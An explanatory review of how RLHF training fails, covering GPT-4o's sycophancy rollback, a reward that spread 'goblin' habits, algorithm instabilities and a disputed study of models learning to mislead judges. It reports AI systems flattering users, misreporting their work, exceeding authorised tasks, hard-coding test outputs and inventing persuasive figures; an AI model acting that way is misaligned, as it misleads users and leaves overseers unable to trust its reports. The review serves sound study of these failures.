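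OpenAI's expert testers came closer to finding the fault. Besides a general sense that something was off, some worried about the model's tone and style. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed a few subjective warnings against the favourable numbers and chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The model had flattered people and, according to OpenAI, had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health.

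Users who gave a thumbs-up may have accurately reported how a reply felt at the time, but a pleasant reply can still be bad advice. The update did well on users' immediate preferences, but OpenAI rejected it after considering the wider effects, so whether it was better than its predecessor depends on which judgement counts as true quality. OpenAI did not publish results for intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can't tell whether the same run had produced a better model earlier.

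### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much less serious fault to a particular reward signal. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. It found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. It produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses did. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words,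 which shows the theory's starting condition in a commercial system.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the two words rose by nearly the same proportion without them, presumably because one set of weights produces both kinds of response. OpenAI also describes a loop in which one model's outputs become supervised training data, from which the next model can learn the habit. It found many examples containing the two words in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, but that model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

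This kind of inheritance makes the KL penalty less protective, because the penalty helps to preserve any exploit the reference model already has. An exploit that is rare at the start of one run may be common at the start of the next. The earlier three-response example included both cases, with one hack starting at 2% and the other at 30%.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the goblin mentions. Nothing suggests that these mentions made the models worse overall than their reference models. No evaluation score had dropped sharply, and a single goblin in an answer might even have pleased the reader. The case shows that a model can exploit a style reward, but OpenAI does not say whether that reward came from a network trained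 on human comparisons, so it may not have involved the usual kind of RLHF reward model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for complex tasks with little human assistance. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's internal tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

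Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also made progress on "model laziness", a tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. A user who saw only the finished work might well have preferred the more persistent model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats the company's reasons for holding back the earlier version but does not identify a cause in training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which shows that the company released the new model knowing it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing its work. The two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations.

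No public evidence ties GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour to a learned reward model, so the case does not show that RLHF caused it. A reward for completed tasks could encourage a model to continue without permission and hide its failures, but the behaviour could also come from supervised examples or a programmatic reward. The case is still relevant to detection because OpenAI tested for specific kinds of misconduct and acted on the results before release.

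### Finding a hack that wins comparisons

A developer cannot tell from an overall win rate whether an improved policy has also learned to exploit its reward, so they need to measure suspected exploits separately. Comparing responses of similar length limits the influence of padding. Sycophancy tests should include users who are wrong as well as users who are right, since a model that agrees with both has not become more helpful. Counting words and phrases at each checkpoint could reveal a habit like the goblins before readers find it annoying. Developers should also take these measurements on models from before supervised fine-tuning, because comparing a policy with its reference model misses faults they share.

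Evaluators, whether people or models, should not share the reward's bias. For GPT-4o, this would have meant giving more weight to expert testers, or asking users later whether the advice had been good. Even then, developers can only test for exploits that somebody has thought of. Open-ended use by experienced testers is less precise, but it produced the only warning before the GPT-4o launch, and users' complaints prompted the investigation that uncovered the goblins.

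None of these cases gives a failure rate. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. If the withdrawn update was one of them, the observed failure rate would be one in five. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%. But released updates are not a random sample of training runs, because they exclude candidates that OpenAI rejected and each can combine many separately tested changes. Successful runs also rarely lead to a public investigation, and mild exploits that users like may never be discovered. Estimating the rate would require a record of every run, including the abandoned ones, with the same tests for each.

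## How often is the learning algorithm at fault?

A run can also fail because of the algorithm that updates the policy, however good the reward model is. If the proxy reward drops, or levels off far below what the policy could reach, the algorithm has failed to maximise the reward it was given. The algorithm is also the more likely cause if choosing the highest-scoring of 16 samples (best-of-*n*) improves quality but an RL run with the same reward model doesn't.

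### How PPO updates a policy

Most early reports of instability concern PPO. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes PPO as a repeated cycle involving four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. In each cycle, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model then scores each finished response, and PPO subtracts the KL penalty token by token.

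The score arrives only at the end of a response, but PPO has to decide which of its tokens to make more probable. The critic helps by predicting, at every token, how much reward is still to come. Take the earlier post about the missed shifts, and suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.6 for the summary so far. The policy then writes that the woman is down for the wrong week, and the prediction drops to 0.2. That change of −0.4 counts against the words just written. In symbols, the change at token *t* is

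$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the prompt and the text so far, *V* is the critic's prediction, *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is any reward received at that token and γ is the discount factor. PPO adds up this change and later ones to estimate the advantage, meaning how much better the token was than the policy's average choice at that point:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

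The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the next change in the critic's prediction, so any error in the critic directly affects the update. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the estimate is the reward received minus the critic's prediction at that token. This estimate is less biased but much noisier.

PPO then changes the policy's weights. Let ρ<sub>*t*</sub> be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO maximises the average of

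$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, clipping stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20%, if its advantage is negative. The limit applies to each batch separately, and ten batches in a row could raise a token's probability about sixfold, so clipping doesn't keep the policy near the reference model over a whole run. The critic trains on the rewards that the responses received.

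A poor critic can therefore damage a policy even with a perfect reward model. If the critic's prediction is too low before a token and correct after it, the algorithm gives that token too much credit.

### What went wrong in early open work

Zheng and colleagues ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. The training loss settled and the proxy reward rose, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses correspondingly better. The policy's responses had become longer and more predictable, with fixed patterns that scored unusually well. Zheng and colleagues call this "pattern collapse" and treat it as an instability of PPO. It looks more like overoptimization than a breakdown of training, since the reward kept rising.

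They then tried many changes to the algorithm. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation did not help. Normalising rewards and clipping them to a narrow range kept training steady for a while, but response length and KL distance still drifted upward, which suggested the same problem would appear later. Only a KL penalty or a bonus for varied output gave lasting stability, and the bonus was very sensitive to its settings. Training the critic before the policy made the first updates steadier. Skipping supervised fine-tuning severely damaged the model's language ability.

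PPO-max, which combines the most effective changes, ran stably for 10,000 steps. On English harmlessness prompts, annotators preferred its responses 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. Changing the algorithm therefore turned a poor run into a useful one, but this does not prove that PPO caused the original problem, because a setting that makes the policy change more slowly also delays its exploitation of a faulty reward model.

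*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a clearer breakdown. As part of a study of how RLHF makes a model forget earlier skills, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO. In failed runs, the model suddenly refused to answer or broke off in mid-sentence, and its reward dropped. Batches of 128 and 2,048 responses were both unstable, so they settled on 512. When the KL penalty's weight was below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching the reward achieved with a weight of 0.05. They saw this across more than 20 runs. Someone who saw only the collapsed model might wrongly conclude that it had optimized the reward too far.

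The critic's loss rose sharply before or during each collapse. Lin and colleagues tried higher, lower and changing learning rates for the critic, with little benefit. They then went back to a checkpoint from three iterations before the failure, started a new critic and trained it for one iteration before resuming the policy's training. The run reached a much higher reward but usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations. The critic probably contributed, but the rise in its loss could also be a symptom of the collapse, because a policy that abruptly changes its writing makes the critic's old predictions wrong.

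Even with their final settings, Lin and colleagues ran three random seeds and kept the best model. This was a sensible way to get a model to study, but the best result doesn't show how often training fails. If half of all runs failed, at least one of three would still succeed seven times out of eight.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a failure caused by a programming error. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would usually produce incoherent text. But the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training favoured text that would get low ratings but was still close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller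 stop a run, as workers can on a Toyota assembly line.

Here the labels were correct, and PPO efficiently optimized the objective it was given. A plot of output quality would have looked like one from a run whose reward did not match the goal from the first step. Fluent but bad output therefore does not prove reward hacking, and a developer should check the code before blaming the reward model.

### Replacing the critic

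Many later methods avoid the critic's errors by removing it. They build on REINFORCE, an older algorithm that raises the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the updates less noisy, and it doesn't change their average as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response itself. PPO's critic supplies such a baseline. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) instead samples *G* responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

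$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In practice, the denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Suppose a model gives four answers to a maths problem, and the one correct answer gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. RLOO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1 and each of the others −0.33, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

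Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so they don't single out the step where an answer went wrong, but they also have no critic whose errors could mislead the policy. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards also gives extra weight to rare successes. A correct answer has an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only correct one among 16, and 1 if half are correct.

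GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update, and several later methods fix problems with the clipping. With a limit of 20%, a token whose probability is 1% can rise only to 1.2% before it stops contributing to the update, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. The limit therefore favours tokens that are already likely. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, sets a looser limit on increases than on decreases, which helps keep the output varied.

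DAPO also changes how token losses are averaged. GRPO first averages within each response, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets the same total penalty as one of 1,000, and only a tenth of the penalty per token. This weakens the pressure against long wrong answers. DAPO weights all tokens for a prompt equally.

GSPO uses a single probability ratio for the whole response, which suits a reward given to the whole response. CISPO caps the ratio but keeps every token in the update, whereas PPO drops tokens whose ratios have passed the limit.

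### When sampling and training software disagree

Even without a critic, updates can go wrong because developers usually generate responses with one program, such as vLLM, and compute updates with another, such as FSDP. Both load the same weights, but they use different low-level code, add numbers in different orders and may round differently. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs therefore assign different probabilities to the same token. As a result, the policy learns from text sampled with slightly different probabilities than the training program computes.

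The ratio that the algorithm should use has two parts:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\text{new weights})}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(\text{old weights})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\text{new weights})}{\pi_{\text{train}}(\text{old weights})} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\text{old weights})}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(\text{old weights})}$$

The first factor on the right measures what the policy has learned since sampling. The second would be exactly 1 if the two programs agreed. According to *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the average difference in a token's probability is small, but the largest can reach 1.0, which means one program gives the token a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0.

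One remedy is to make the programs agree more closely, for example by computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision in both. Another is truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the second factor but caps the multiplier. The cap prevents a few extreme tokens from dominating a batch but leaves some bias. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that this token-by-token correction takes the preceding text as given, so it doesn't adjust for how likely the sampling program was to write that text.

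The best remedy depends on the cause. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares corrections for several kinds of mismatch. When the sampling program used weights stored at reduced precision, a method called score centering worked best on its own. When the program received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering alone fell behind, and training also needed importance sampling. A third cause is reporting the wrong probabilities. Some samplers discard unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest before drawing one, so they have to report the rescaled values.

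These faults have nothing to do with human preferences, and their effects can be large. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that using 32-bit precision in the last layer raised the expected plateau in a maths model's success rate from 52% to 61%. A developer could easily have blamed the lower figure on the training data or the reward.

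### ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL methods. In most of their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one. They used no KL penalty. A program checked the answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit, and failures mostly reflected the algorithm.

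With the same task and reward, small changes to the algorithm altered how long training remained stable:

| Method | Stable for about |
|---|---|
| Baseline, similar to GRPO with DAPO's clipping | 3,500 GPU-hours |
| Baseline with a different upper clipping limit | 5,000 GPU-hours |
| With 32-bit precision in the last layer | 6,000 GPU-hours |
| With CISPO | 7,000 GPU-hours |
| ScaleRL, which combines the best choices | At least 16,000 GPU-hours |

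Instability often came with responses that ran past the length limit. In runs with 768 responses per batch, training typically broke down once the software was cutting off 10% to 15% of them, and performance did not recover without intervention. Under ScaleRL, which interrupts long reasoning with a phrase telling the model to give its final answer, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

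For each stable method, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the success rate *R* on 1,000 held-out problems, as a function of the compute *C* used so far:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting success rate, *A* is the level the curve approaches, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which half the gain has been achieved, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. They usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when results were less regular.

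Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the first half predicted an eventual success rate of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pretraining, predicted 100%. Forecasts for a larger model and for several 16,000-hour runs also closely matched the later results.

These forecasts were easier than they may look. With the fitted values for the longest run, *C*<sub>mid</sub> = 10,909 and *B* = 1.70, the formula puts 93% of the total gain in the first 50,000 hours and 5% in the next 50,000. The second half therefore tested whether a nearly flat curve would stay flat. It did, which is good evidence of stability. But the formula can't predict a collapse, because it never falls when *A* is above the starting rate. Khatri and colleagues note that forecasts matched longer training for stable methods, but a developer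 doesn't know in advance whether a new method is stable.

Each repair also mattered less when combined with the others. When Khatri and colleagues removed ScaleRL's components one at a time, the final success rate barely changed, even when they replaced CISPO with DAPO or dropped the extra precision. Removing a component mostly slowed training. The extra precision still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, so choices that seem minor on one model may matter on another.

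Stable training does not guarantee progress on other tasks. Runs with smaller batches kept improving on held-out problems from the training dataset but stopped improving early on separate benchmarks. Nothing suggests that the model had exploited the answer checker.

### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Reward can also rise while the policy loses its best answers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this with

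$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{an optimal response}\mid x)}\right]$$

which is the average number of samples needed to get a response with the highest possible reward. A low number means good coverage.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The best has a reward of 1 and a probability of 5%, the second best has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 65%, and a bad one has a reward of 0 and a probability of 30%. The average reward is 0.635, so the first two are both above average. If each response has one adjustable parameter, ordinary gradient ascent changes that parameter in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This product is 0.05 × 0.365 = 0.018 for the best response and 0.65 × 0.265 = 0.172 for the second best. The second best response's parameter rises so much faster that the best response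 loses probability, even though the average reward rises. The ideal reweighting would have made the best response more probable from the start.

Huang and colleagues construct a case in which this goes much further. The starting model needs at most six samples, on average, to find an optimal response. During training, the probability of that response falls to a level that is exponentially smaller the closer to optimal the developer wants the final policy to be. The updates become tiny, so recovery takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients, so noisy sampling is not the cause. A KL penalty doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is too weak to stop the early drop in probability.

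Their remedy is to use a strong penalty but regularly replace the reference model with the latest policy, so that each stage is a small step. They prove that versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets learn efficiently when the starting model already has good coverage. The proof covers a simplified policy that learns only a linear function of fixed features. They expect coverage collapse in practice because their example is so simple, but a constructed example with one prompt can't show how common the collapse is.

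Resets have a cost when the reward is wrong. If every stage reached its optimum with penalty weight β, then *k* stages would produce

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

which is the same policy as a single stage with a penalty *k* times weaker. In the earlier three-response example with a 2% hack, one stage at β = 0.1 raises quality from 0.743 to 0.818. Five stages lower it to 0.471. Poor coverage can even help by accident, if the response that the policy stops sampling is a high-scoring exploit. A method that preserves access to the highest-scoring responses would preserve access to the exploit too.

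### How much do repeated runs differ?

In 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned that its runs varied considerably and that repeating them with human labellers was expensive. It attributed one policy's poor performance to randomness in RL.

Recent estimates range widely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs that differ only in their random seed. To compare two methods, a developer then needs this many seeds for each:

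$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the gain to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. A 5-point gain requires 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. *What Broke & Why* stresses that σ must come from independent runs, since the variation between checkpoints in one run measures something else.

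Other work finds much smaller differences:

- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation was below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one.
- *DAGent* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent, found standard deviations below 1.6 points over three seeds. No seed reversed its ranking against ordinary GRPO.
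- *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with RLOO. Their average scores differed by about 2 points or less, against a gain from RL of about 5 points.
- Khatri and colleagues repeated ScaleRL three times, and the fitted final success rate varied by at most 1.5 points in either direction.

The improvement over 2023 is probably real, since current methods don't routinely need the best of three runs. But three runs are too few to estimate the true spread well. If scores follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 1 point is compatible with a true value between about 0.5 and 6 points, which includes the estimate in *What Broke & Why*. Even if all three runs succeed, at the 95% confidence level the rate of collapse could be as high as 63%.

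### Do these results apply to learned reward models?

Almost all the recent evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, such as a matching answer or a passed test, but some of it should apply to RLHF too. The sampling and training programs compute different probabilities for the same token whatever the source of the reward, so correcting the mismatch should also help RLHF. Fixing the clipping rule or preventing the software from cutting off too many responses should help as well.

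Other parts of the algorithm may behave differently with a learned reward model. A reward that is either right or wrong has a fixed scale, whereas a learned reward model gives slightly different scores even to equally good responses. If two responses score 2.00 and 2.01, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and 1, as if they had scored 0 and 10, so a meaningless difference produces as large an update as a real one. RLOO keeps the size of the difference, but then a single extreme score can dominate the update.

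ScaleRL also trains without a KL penalty, which makes sense when a higher reward nearly always means a more correct answer. Better algorithms make collapse less likely, but they don't make a learned reward model more accurate, so the same stability could let training continue well past the point where quality peaks. A run that would have collapsed at step 2,000 might instead continue smoothly to step 7,000 and end up worse than its starting model.

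Models can also exploit programmatic checks. A model asked to write a function can pass a fixed set of tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, and it can pass a check on the final answer by reaching the correct number through bad reasoning. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheating by a finished model doesn't show which reward, if any, trained it to cheat, but it is a reason not to treat verifiable rewards as equivalent to true quality.

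Fu and colleagues provide the closest thing to a failure count for learned reward models: four of their twelve combinations of model and algorithm collapsed. That count does not isolate the algorithm's effect, because changing only the reward greatly improved the last checkpoint. Researchers could separate the causes by training the same model twice on the same maths problems, once with an answer checker and once with a reward model that imitates human graders. The algorithm would be the likely cause if both runs collapsed at a similar point, whereas the reward model would be the likely cause if only the second run got worse.

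## How much reported failure comes from faulty experiments?

RLHF can appear to fail when the fault is in how researchers set up the experiment. Nobody knows how often this happens, because outsiders rarely re-run a training experiment or read its code. Three researchers did both for one widely cited result and found problems that the paper had not made clear.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025) that RLHF made models better at convincing people but no more accurate. If this held for RLHF in general, it would cast doubt on the early gain too, since much of the evidence for that gain comes from people's preferences.

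### The original experiment

Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, by instructing them to deceive or training them on malicious examples. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether the same behaviour appears when nobody intends it. They described their setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and said the behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices".

One task used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one from each question's four options. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had to choose an answer and write an argument for it. In the other task, a different 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests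 for that problem, an average of 34.

Both policies went through supervised fine-tuning and then PPO. On QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models. One was task-specific and was trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY answers. The other was general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this reward imitated the judges' habits. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

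People then judged outputs from the starting and trained models on 250 questions from each dataset, without knowing which model produced each one. For QuALITY, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Training | Change in approval, in points | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
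|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, and it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, which matters because a model that fixes its obvious mistakes is left mostly with subtle ones that are harder to catch. Each sample had about 100 such questions, so an increase of 24 points is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

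The trained models' errors were often more plausible. One trained model invented figures for the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a judge cited them as a reason to believe it. A program written by a trained model passed all four of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The starting model's program for the same problem failed the judge's first test and every test in the dataset. Training had therefore improved the program somewhat, although both programs counted as wrong.

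The QuALITY judges had little chance of checking an argument thoroughly. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,700 words, which takes most adults around 15 minutes to read. Even before RL, the judges were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The experiment therefore measures how RLHF affects people who don't have time to check, which is often but not always the case.

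As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies with correctness itself as the reward. These policies became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong answers far less often than wrong answers from the policies trained on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the PPO code worked and that the imperfect rewards had made the errors more convincing.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe setting out to build on that paper and coming to doubt it. They posted their findings on LessWrong on 1 December 2025, and a version appeared in ICLR's 2026 blog track. They first re-ran the original code for QuALITY with the general reward model. The proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper.

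Chandna and colleagues also noticed that their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The supervised checkpoint that Wen's team had released already answered B 88.5% of the time. They looked for a cause in the code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage, before showing it to the policy. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified about 86–88% of the shortened ones as not containing enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when it had the full story, so its classifications are reasonable, though imperfect, evidence.

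A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would score about 56% or 57%. The original policy started at about 52%, so it had very little room to improve, and its failure to become more accurate is weak evidence about RLHF. The 56% or 57% ceiling is approximate, because the wording of a question and its options may give away part of the answer. If the control used the same shortened stories, such cues could help explain why accuracy rose when correctness was the reward.

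The reward model saw none of the story. It received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it could judge whether the argument sounded plausible but not whether the passage supported it. The covariance condition from the theory shows why this matters. If the policy chooses the correct answer with probability *p*, then for that question

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u,r) = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{correct}} - \bar r_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

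where the last two terms are the average scores of arguments for the correct and the wrong answer. Without the story, the reward model can separate those averages only if arguments for the truth happen to sound better. If they don't, the covariance is zero, and optimization has no tendency to make the policy more accurate.

The starting model's preference for B also means that even a perfect reward model would push the policy only weakly towards the right answer. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the policy chooses each answer half the time, but about 0.10 if it chooses B 88.5% of the time on every question and 0.02 if it chooses the same letter 98% of the time. The policy can still increase its reward by writing better arguments for the letter it usually chooses, and about half of those arguments defend a wrong answer.

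### With the full story

Chandna and colleagues rebuilt this version of the experiment and gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, less than an average passage, so they switched to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also instructed the policy to reason before answering, whereas the original had chosen an answer and then defended it. They instructed the new reward model to judge whether the answer was correct and to distrust quotations that did not match the story.

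| Model and instructions | Access to the story | Accuracy before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | Start of the story for the policy, none for the reward model | About 52%, about 50% |
| Llama 3.1, new | Start of the story for the policy, none for the reward model | Stayed close to chance |
| Llama 3.1, new | Full story for both | 49%, 72% |

With the full story, proxy reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy went from 36% to 70% over 536 steps, according to the run's training curves. The starting accuracy was well below chance, presumably because unfinished answers counted as wrong, so part of the increase came from learning to finish. Accuracy dipped during the first 75 steps as more responses ran out of space before reaching an answer, so a researcher who stopped there would have reported another failure of RLHF.

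The run with Llama 3.1 and the shortened stories is an ablation, an experiment that removes or restores one part of a setup to see what that part does. The two Llama 3.1 runs differed mainly in how much of the story the models received, so the gap between near-chance accuracy and 72% is good evidence that the missing text had prevented the policy from learning.

The ablation does not show why the hacking disappeared. Chandna and colleagues define hacking as a rise in proxy reward with a fall in accuracy, and by that definition it was already absent from the run with shortened stories. That run had both of the faults they blame, so something else must have kept accuracy from falling. It could have been the newer model, the new instructions, or the changes to the learning rate and KL penalty. They reasonably argue that any of these explanations would make the original result fragile. But their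 summary attributes the hacking entirely to the missing information, when their ablation shows that missing information was not sufficient to cause it, though it may have been necessary.

The new instructions might have mattered a great deal because they describe an automatic check that marks each quotation as genuine or unverified before it reaches the reward model. If this check stayed on during the ablation, the reward model could penalise invented quotations without access to the story, which would remove one of the main ways of making a wrong answer convincing.

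Whether the ablation hacked its reward also depends on the definition of hacking. If its proxy reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, the policy was still gaining reward without improving, which most researchers would call reward hacking. The original drop in accuracy was only 1.8 points on 250 questions, which could easily be noise, so it is weak evidence that one run hacked its reward and another did not.

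### The original authors' reply

The forum version of the re-examination includes a reply from Wen's team, who stand by their main claim. They say the reward models were flawed by design, to imitate supervision by people who lack the time to check a long text. They add that they did not prompt the policy to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They also point out that ordinary preference models can be exploited too, yet nobody says that developers who use one are trying to produce a deceptive model.

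They also defend the shortened stories as realistic. Popular RL software truncates long inputs, and many smaller AI companies cannot afford to train on full documents, though the largest can. To defend hiding the story, they cite earlier experiments with QuALITY in which judges had to rely on what AI systems or other people told them about a text.

Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had help the reward model lacked. In the experiments Wen's team had borrowed from, some judges heard both sides of a debate, and a tool checked whether quotations were genuine. The reward model also differed from the people in Wen and colleagues' own study, who could search the passage for three minutes. A reward model that saw the passage but made hurried mistakes would have imitated those people better.

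What a reader could have known matters more than the dispute over intent. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions the truncation or the reward model's limited information. The appendix leaves the passage out of its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it. A careful reader could therefore have taken both omissions for shorthand.

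In their reply, Wen's team describe the work as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a particular flaw so that they can study it. This is a more modest claim than the paper's. A model organism can show that RLHF with a poorly informed reward model makes wrong answers more persuasive, which the human study supports, but not how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Evaluators are sometimes poorly informed in practice, for instance when people rate answers to questions they cannot research, and the original result is still a useful warning for such tasks.

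### What the re-examination did not test

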